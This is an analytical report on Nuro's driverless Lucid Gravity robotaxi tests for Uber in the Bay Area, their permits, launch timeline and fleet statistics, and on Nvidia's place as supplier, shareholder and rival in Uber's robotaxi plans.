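AB 1777, a state law that took effect on 1 July 2026, lets police give a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, officers had nobody to ticket. The law also gives companies two minutes to direct their cars out of an area after emergency officials send an electronic order to clear it. Both provisions matter more to Nuro now that its cars have no operator who could talk to an officer or drive around a fire engine. The DMV had planned to finish broader rules in 2026, including the replacement for disengagement reports.

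### The limits on file

The DMV's permit allows driverless tests of the Gravity in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at up to 45 mph, according to Electrek. InsideEVs adds that it allows tests in light rain and fog. Faisal dates the permit to May 2026, while InsideEVs dates it to April.

The 2026 permit was an update to an existing one. In the summer of 2024, as Nvidia reported at the time, the DMV had approved driverless tests in Los Altos, Menlo Park, Mountain View and Palo Alto at any time of day, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. The update added a new vehicle and widened the area from four cities to two counties. The permitted hours and weather conditions seem to have stayed the same.

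Nuro gave similar limits in the plan it wrote for the Texas emergency services in April 2026:

| | California driverless permit | Texas plan, no operator | Texas plan, with operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | Houston area | Houston area |
| Roads | Not stated in reports | Surface streets with limits up to 45 mph | Highways with limits up to 70 mph |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 45 mph | 70 mph |
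| Hours | Day and night | Day and night | Day and night |
| Weather | Light rain and fog | Light rain, light to moderate fog | Light rain, light to moderate fog |

The match suggests that the California limits are Nuro's own operational design domain (ODD), not restrictions the DMV added. A company describes its ODD in its application, so the permit usually reflects what the company asked for. The two documents also give the speeds, hours and weather that were missing when Ferguson promised a "very broad" ODD. The ODD is broad in its hours and number of streets but narrow in speed. The paid service could be narrower still, since a company may test in conditions in which it does not yet want to offer paid rides.

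Excluding freeways would make Uber's longer trips much slower. On surface streets a car might average 25 mph, so a 25-mile trip up the Peninsula would take an hour. The same trip takes 25 minutes at 60 mph on the freeway, and few passengers would choose the slower car. The Texas plan limits which roads the car can use as well as its speed, so a Gravity could not use a road with a 50 mph limit even if it drove slowly. Some of Santa Clara County's expressways have 50 mph limits, and the car would have to avoid them if the same rule applies in California.

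Weather is a smaller obstacle in the Bay Area than in most American cities, but the launch falls in the wet season. The cars have to come to a safe stop in heavy rain, and Uber would then need to send human drivers to customers who had booked a robotaxi. Nuro should at least learn from testing through the winter how often that happens.

San Francisco lies outside both counties, so Nuro would need the DMV to enlarge the permitted area before it could test there without an operator. Headlines about robotaxis "in San Francisco" refer to the wider region.

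### The tests announced on 24 November

Nuro, Lucid and Uber announced on 24 November 2026 that Gravitys had begun driving on public roads with no safety operator. The cars are driving in Sunnyvale, Mountain View, Palo Alto and Los Altos, and the companies plan to add other parts of the Bay Area in 2027 (Gil, *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, 2026). The cars in Houston still have operators (GeekRadar, *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty*, 2026), although Nuro's Texas plan already describes driverless operation there.

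All four cities are in Santa Clara County, and Nuro's 2024 approval covered three of them. The four cities had about 340,000 residents at the 2020 census, an eighth of the population of the two counties in the permit. Starting there is sensible because Nuro, which has its headquarters in Mountain View, has years of recordings from these streets and can reach a stranded car quickly. It also makes the tests easier, so good results in Palo Alto would be weak evidence of how well the system drives in denser or hillier places.

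Nuro had first run the car empty on its closed course in Las Vegas, where engineers decide in advance who will step into the road. Until November, the car had always had an operator on board on public streets to handle events no one had planned.

In its Texas plan, Nuro sets out who takes over an operator's duties other than braking. If the car detects a police vehicle's lights and siren, it is supposed to stop by itself, disable its motor, lock its brakes and turn on its hazard lights. The officers phone a remote specialist, and the car stays where it is until they confirm that it can leave. After a crash, the car will not try to drive itself, and Nuro sends staff and tows it away. This is cautious, but a minor bump could leave a car blocking a lane until the tow truck comes.

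Braking also depends entirely on electronics once nobody can reach the pedal. According to GeekRadar, Nuro's software specifies a rate of deceleration, such as 4 metres per second squared, rather than a brake-line pressure. Lucid's car then calculates how much of that to get from its motors, which recover energy as they slow the wheels, and how much from its hydraulic brakes. Sensors report how much braking force is available, so the software can leave a longer gap when there is less than usual. Nuro's code does not have to be written for Lucid's particular brakes, but it relies on the car reporting the available force accurately.

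Passengers in a driverless car have no driver to ask why it has stopped. An image from Lucid shows a message on the cabin screen saying that the car is waiting for pedestrians, whom a person in the back may not be able to see. Passengers will also be able to contact support or tell the car to pull over. Uber's employees will be the first to find out whether the screen and these options are enough when the car stops for no obvious reason.

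### How many cars drive without an operator

Kothari reports that the driverless tests include more than 100 Gravitys, all with hardware and software upgrades over the cars in the supervised phase, but doesn't say what the upgrades are. Gil, Maxwell and GeekRadar don't give the number of cars. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) notes that the news report it summarises gives no fleet size, trip count or distance.

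The figure seems to be the size of the whole test fleet. The Next Web counted 100 engineering cars in April, and Faisal writes that Lucid has delivered more than 100 for the programme. If all of them were driving empty in the Bay Area, none would be left for the supervised tests in Houston. Lucid could have built a second batch, which would also explain the upgrades, but nobody has reported one. More likely, the 100 cars belong to a programme that now includes driverless tests, and far fewer go out without an operator on a given day, since companies normally begin such tests with a handful.

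The number of cars determines how much the tests can show before launch. There are 127 days from 24 November to the end of March. If each car drove 50 miles a day, 100 cars would cover 635,000 miles in that time and 10 cars would cover 63,500. Even if the 100 cars had no at-fault crashes, their true crash rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7 per million miles, compared with roughly 1.9 for human drivers. For 10 cars, the upper limit would be about 47. Even the larger fleet could therefore not establish in four months that the car is safer than a human driver. The tests can find frequent problems, such as cars that stop and need help, but Nuro will have to base the rest of its case on supervised driving and simulation.

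### How the launch date moved

| When | What the companies planned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First launch in a major US city in 2026 | O’Melveny |
| October 2025 | Driverless rides in the Bay Area in 2026 | Bloomberg |
| January 2026 | Commercial launch in the Bay Area later in 2026 | Vimal |
| May 2026 | Driverless tests and launch both later in 2026 | Engadget, Electrek |
| June 2026 | Bay Area launch still due in 2026 | Faisal |
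| November 2026 | Launch in the first quarter of 2027 | Gil |

The partners' press release, which O'Melveny (2025) reproduced, made the original promise without naming a city. Bloomberg reported three months later that they had chosen the Bay Area, and the companies repeated the 2026 target at CES, according to Vimal (2026). They kept that target after receiving the DMV permit. A spokesperson said at the time that driverless testing would begin later in the year, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*.

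Gil, GeekRadar and Faisal report the new date, but none cites a reason from the companies. Faisal calls the change a slip of a quarter. The driverless tests did start in 2026, as the spokesperson had said they would, but about six months after the permit. A launch before the new year would then have left 37 days for driverless testing, employee rides and the remaining permits, so the old date had become unrealistic by November. It is less clear what took up those six months. Nuro may have found faults during the supervised tests or been waiting for the upgraded cars. A company that discovers it isn't ready should delay, and a few months is a short delay for this industry.

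The new date leaves little room for delay. AiSeek lists the remaining steps in this order: driverless tests, employee rides, vehicle production and public launch. Samarth Kejriwal, who runs Uber's autonomous business, expects "our first driverless passenger rides in the coming months", and the quarter ends in four months. Lucid was due to start building the service cars in late 2026, but neither Gil nor Kothari reports that it has begun. The partners could open with a few dozen cars, but these would still have to be production cars or prototypes. Production cars would also have to repeat some of the tests, because Lucid will be fitting the sensors itself. Houston is to follow later in 2027.

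By early December the companies do not appear to have announced the first employee ride without an operator or a date for the public opening. Uber also has other suppliers. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reports that Uber began offering fully driverless rides in Las Vegas on 2 December with Motional, which belongs to Hyundai. A further delay would probably hurt Nuro more than Uber, because this is Nuro's only announced robotaxi programme and some of Uber's investment in Nuro depends on milestones.

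## Nvidia's place in Uber's robotaxi plans, October 2025 to December 2026

Uber could cope with another delay at Nuro because many other companies are preparing robotaxis for its app. Most of them also buy from Nvidia, which now plans to put cars running its own driving software on Uber.

### The goal of 100,000 vehicles

On 28 October 2025, Nvidia said it could help Uber expand its self-driving fleet to 100,000 vehicles "over time, starting in 2027", according to The Robot Report's *NVIDIA partners with Uber to deploy AVs starting in 2027* (2025). Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) also describes the total as an eventual goal. A week later, on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, for the timeline and who would own the cars. Khosrowshahi answered only the ownership question, saying that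 Uber would put up some of its own money early on and that investment funds would later own the fleets, much as property funds own hotels.

Nvidia offered its Hyperion design and its driving software to carmakers and developers working with Uber, and Uber offered its ride-hailing network and data. Uber did not announce an order for 100,000 computers or cars. Uber had already agreed in January 2025 to share some of its driving data to improve Nvidia's models. In October the two companies added a joint "data factory", which uses Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models for simulating the physical world, to sort driving recordings and prepare them for training.

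Nvidia named seven developers, including Nuro, as partners it shares with Uber, so the Gravity robotaxis probably count towards the goal. Khosrowshahi also mentioned an initial 5,000 vehicles from the carmaker Stellantis. With the 35,000 Lucids that Uber has committed to buy, that makes 40,000, if the Midsize robotaxi also uses Nvidia's computer. The other 60,000 would have to come from orders that Uber had not announced at the time.

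Nvidia calls its design "level 4-ready". GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream* explains that such a car has the equipment for Level 4 but still needs regulatory approval or more testing before it can drive itself.

### What followed in 2026

Until March 2026, Nvidia's main role in Uber's plans was to equip other companies' systems. On 16 March the two companies announced a fleet that would run entirely on Nvidia's driving software. According to Uber and NVIDIA's *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities*, the cars will start in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and reach 28 cities by 2028. In each city, Nvidia will first collect local driving data, then start service with operators in the cars, and later remove the operators.

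The schedule is very fast. If the first two cities opened at the end of June 2027, Uber and Nvidia would have 18 months to add the other 26 by the end of 2028, or one every three weeks. Across all its suppliers, Uber had self-driving cars in seven cities in August 2026. In a notice attached to its own version of the announcement, Nvidia (2026) warned that many of the products described would be available only "when-and-if" they were ready. Such notices are routine, but the timing and completion of this plan are in fact uncertain.

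In June, Nvidia (2026) added a robotaxi programme in Munich, due to launch later that year with driving software from Autobrains. The partners had not yet named the carmaker. In October, Potter found in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects Nvidia had just presented was running as a full commercial service.

As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have opened a public service with Nvidia's driving software or launched the Munich programme. Most of what they announced is not due until 2027. Nvidia has demonstrably supplied the Nuro programme with the computer that runs Nuro's software in the test cars.

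Uber's forecast for its whole network is far below the goal. According to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), Khosrowshahi said in November that Uber expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 by 2027. The second figure presumably refers to the end of 2027. If the fleet then doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 during 2033. The 700 also include cars from Waymo, which Nvidia does not list among Uber's partners, so fewer than 700 must count towards the goal.

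On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi said that each self-driving car on the app often makes somewhere between the mid-20s and low 30s in trips a day. At 28 trips a day each, 700 cars would make about 137,000 trips a week, or about one in 2,200 of the roughly 300 million rides and deliveries Uber handles weekly. With 100,000 cars, the share would be 6.5%.

### Thor, Hyperion and Nvidia's own driving software

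A company can buy the Thor computer alone, adopt the whole Hyperion design, or also take Nvidia's driving software. Wu announced in June 2025, in *NVIDIA DRIVE Full-Stack Autonomous Vehicle Software Rolls Out*, that this software, DRIVE AV, was in full production and that customers could use all or part of it.

| What a company takes from Nvidia | What it still has to find elsewhere | Example among Uber's partners |
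|---|---|---|
| Thor | Sensors, their layout, driving software | Waabi |
| Hyperion | Driving software | Autobrains |
| Hyperion and Nvidia's driving software | The car | Mercedes-Benz |

Nuro's robotaxi belongs in the first row, or close to it, because Nuro chooses its own sensors and writes nearly all of the software. In September 2026, Nvidia again described the car's Thor computer as part of its Hyperion platform, but that does not mean the Gravity has Hyperion's sensors.

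Alpamayo is a separate set of models, simulation tools and recordings that Nvidia publishes for any developer to adapt. It is also a central part of the system Nvidia plans to run on Uber. Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, takes in video, the car's recent movement, route guidance and written instructions. An engineer could replay a recording, tell the model to leave more room beside parked cars, and see how its path and written reasoning change.

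Nvidia does not trust the Alpamayo model to drive without checks, so it pairs the model with conventional software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the reason during a test ride described in Hawkins's *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*: "We don't know what it can't do." Huang called the combination "unique", but Hawkins pointed out that other developers use it too, and Nuro's hybrid architecture is close to it.

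Nvidia has driven far less on real roads than Waymo or Tesla and relies heavily on simulation to make up for it. An Nvidia executive told Hawkins that, in Nvidia's own comparison, its driver-assistance system needed about as many takeovers as Tesla's. The comparison is weak evidence of how a robotaxi would perform, because both systems had a driver watching the road. Nuro has at least begun driving without an operator in the market where Nvidia plans to start.

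### Uber's partners with and without Nvidia equipment

In September, Nvidia named 14 companies working with it and Uber. Four are carmakers (Lucid, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis) and the other ten, including Nuro, develop driving systems. The table lists the companies about which Nvidia or Uber has given some detail.

| Partner | Nvidia equipment | Plans or service with Uber |
|---|---|---|
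| Nuro | Thor | San Francisco Bay Area, then Houston |
| Waabi | Thor | Robotaxi deployment, no city named |
| Autobrains | Hyperion | Munich |
| Wayve, with Nissan | Hyperion | Pilot in Tokyo |
| Pony.ai | Hyperion and Thor | Zagreb |
| WeRide | Hyperion and Thor, in its GXR model | Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh |
| Zoox | In-vehicle computer, model not stated | Las Vegas, then Los Angeles |
| Mercedes-Benz | Hyperion and Nvidia's driving software | Robotaxis based on the S-Class |

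Avride, May Mobility and Momenta also develop their systems on Nvidia's equipment. In the same post, Nvidia claimed that every major robotaxi programme at commercial scale uses its technology, but Nvidia counts technology used for training and simulation as well as the computer in the car. Tesla appears in the post because it trains its networks on Nvidia's machines.

Nvidia's list of Uber partners does not include Waymo, Baidu or Rivian. They may still buy from Nvidia, but Rivian appears to be taking a different route. Khosrowshahi described its robotaxi as a "full-stack" product that combines Rivian's own software and hardware and uses cheap components. Chapman (2026), in *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian*, reported that Uber or its fleet partners expect to buy 10,000 of the cars, with an option on another 40,000. If Uber used the whole option, it would have more Rivians than Lucids.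 The first Rivians should reach San Francisco and Miami in 2028.

It is uncertain what computer Motional uses in the robotaxis it launched with Uber on 2 December, because Nvidia says only that it will "explore" a wider collaboration with the company. According to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026), Motional had been testing with Uber in Las Vegas since 2022, with human monitors in the cars. Nuro plans to go from first test cars to a public service in about 18 months, which is quick by comparison.

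### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and rival

Nvidia sells Nuro the computer in the car, owns a small part of Nuro, and is preparing a competing service in the same city on the same app. If both keep to their plans, Nuro will open in the Bay Area in the first quarter of 2027 and Nvidia's cars will arrive by the end of June. Nuro might stay ahead for some time. Its Gravitys took almost a year to go from self-driving with an operator to self-driving without one. If Nvidia began rides with an operator in June and took as long, its cars would not be driverless until the middle of 2028.

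Nvidia has no obvious reason to want Nuro to fail. It sells computers whichever company's software wins, its shares in Nuro would be worth more if the robotaxi succeeded, and Nuro is a founding member of Nvidia's safety inspection laboratory. But when a customer also takes Nvidia's software, Nvidia can earn from both products and offer them together at a price that a company selling only software would struggle to match.

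Nuro did not win Bolt as a customer, which chose Nvidia's software for its Lucids, or Lucid itself, at least for private cars. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that Lucid would use Nvidia's complete driving software in upcoming models for the US market. Lucid builds Nuro's robotaxi but is buying from Nvidia the kind of product Nuro wants to sell to carmakers.

Nvidia could also hurt Nuro unintentionally, for instance by giving its own driving team earlier access to a new chip or more help with a fault, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. Data may be a more immediate concern. Uber and Nvidia plan to search fleet recordings for rare situations in their joint data factory, and neither company has said whether these will include recordings from the Nuro robotaxi. If they do, Nuro's cars would supply training material to a competitor, unless Nuro's contracts prevent it.

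Dickmann asked Schwarz whether Nvidia's expansion would leave only one to three groups in the business. Schwarz replied that companies would coexist until 2030 because they serve different needs, and compared them with the many American carmakers that sell similar cars and still make money. His argument is less convincing in the Bay Area, where Nuro and Nvidia would offer Uber the same kind of ride. Nuro's best protection there may be the car. Khosrowshahi expects Nvidia's software to run on any Hyperion 10 vehicle, so Uber could in principle switch such a car to another company's software. A Gravity with sensors that Nuro chose would be harder to switch.

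### What a common platform saves

Nvidia argues that a shared design makes robotaxis cheaper and faster to develop. The strongest part of its argument is that sharing spreads fixed costs over more cars. If designing and testing a computer and a set of sensors cost $200 million, that would be $20,000 per car across 10,000 cars but $2,000 per car across 100,000. Smaller companies gain most because none of them could sell that many cars alone.

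A common design also reduces integration work. If each of the ten developers on Nvidia's list adapted its software to each of the four carmakers' vehicles, there would be 40 projects. With one standard connection, each developer and carmaker would adapt to it once, making 14 projects. Nvidia adds that standardisation speeds up validation and lets fleets learn faster, since recordings from one car are more useful to another with the same sensors.

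The real saving is probably smaller, because Nvidia lets customers change Hyperion's sensors and computers, and each change makes the cars less alike. Their brakes, steering and bodywork differ anyway. Nvidia has not published figures comparing the cost or duration of projects with and without Hyperion.

Fitting the system to the first Gravity took Nuro seven weeks, much less time than the supervised testing that followed, which suggests that installation is not the slowest step. A standard computer would not shorten that testing or the wait for permits.

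### Dependence on one chip supplier

As more robotaxis use Nvidia's computers, a supply problem at Nvidia would delay more of them. XPeng dropped Thor from its 2025 models because it was late, and had time to choose another chip. Uber couldn't switch chips if thousands of finished cars were waiting for a replacement part. Nvidia could also raise its prices once its customers had built their vehicles around Thor.

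A shared fault would be worse than a shortage. Putting two Thors in a car protects against the failure of one chip, but not against a flaw in the software that both run. If engineers found a dangerous flaw in DriveOS, several developers might have to stop their cars on the same day, even though their driving software had nothing in common. Uber has spread its risk across many driving systems, but many of them depend on Nvidia's computers. Rivian and Waymo may therefore be a better hedge for Uber than another developer that uses Thor.

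Schwarz acknowledged that Nuro relies "heavily" on Nvidia for the Uber car, and said the company wants to reduce that risk in the longer term by making its system able to run on more than one kind of chip. Nuro's FTL compiler and its software layer for hiding hardware differences should help, but Schwarz did not name a second chip.

To replace Thor, Nuro would have to recompile its models, check that quantization on the new chip had not changed what the networks detect, measure every delay again, and repeat its fault tests. Lucid might have to alter the power supply and cooling. The ability to switch chips would help Nuro win future customers or negotiate with Nvidia, but it could do little for Gravitys already on the road. A carmaker that uses another company's chips would be a better test of Nuro's claim than the Uber robotaxi.

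### Why Uber works with many suppliers

Khosrowshahi told analysts in August 2026 that Uber wanted to make sure it was "not dependent on one partner". S&P Global (2026) describes an earlier version of this strategy as a marketplace in which partners bear the cost and risk of developing the cars. By early 2026 Uber had also begun investing in companies, including Lucid, to secure enough vehicles. Uber is no longer a neutral marketplace, because it has invested in some of the companies competing for its passengers, including Nuro.

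Khosrowshahi expects several leading self-driving systems to emerge, along with open alternatives, as happened with AI models after many people had expected a single one to dominate. If he is right, suppliers will have to compete for Uber's customers, and Uber can keep more of each fare. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can switch AI models in days, whereas Uber cannot switch driving systems that quickly in a fleet of 10,000 cars containing Nuro's sensors. Khosrowshahi conceded part of this, noting that the cars are physical, regulated products that companies have to launch market by market, but he sees that as a reason for developers to need Uber.

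The approach has drawbacks. Each supplier has to validate its system in each city, and Uber has to run depots and train staff for several kinds of car. Splitting the trips also gives each developer less driving to learn from. Investors also feared that Waymo would take Uber's customers, and Uber's shares had fallen almost 20% in 2026 by late July, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

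### The end of Waymo's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo is the clearest example of what Uber is guarding against. Uber and Waymo agreed in September 2024 to offer Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta only through the Uber app, and both services opened in 2025. They announced no further joint cities after that, and in June 2026 they ended their Phoenix programme, as Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026) reported. The following month Waymo gave notice that it would offer rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026) adds that Uber had complained repeatedly about safety and reliability.

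Waymo's existing fleet will stay on Uber's app after that month, until at least May 2028, when the current contract ends. The exclusivity also restricts Uber, which says it will be able to launch with other self-driving companies in the two cities once the exclusivity ends.

This opens two markets on Uber that have so far been closed to Nuro. Austin looks easier, because Nuro already tests in Houston under the same state's rules and has written a plan for the Texas emergency services. Nuro would probably have to start with the Gravity, since Lucid does not expect to begin making the cheaper Midsize until late 2028. Uber may also need the cars, because it planned for Waymo's fleet in the two cities to grow to hundreds and would have to replace them if the contract lapsed.

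Nuro also appeals to Uber because it has no taxi app. Waymo could leave because it had its own passenger service, whereas Nuro would have to build one or find another ride-hailing partner. That makes Nuro a safer supplier for Uber but weakens Nuro's position when the two negotiate.

Uber has not promised Austin or Atlanta to Nuro. Zoox, Motional and Nvidia could compete for the same places on the app. Nuro still has to show that it can run a public service in its first city. Waymo would remain in both Austin and Atlanta, with almost three years' experience there, so Nuro's cars would have to win passengers from Waymo as well as from other robotaxis on Uber.
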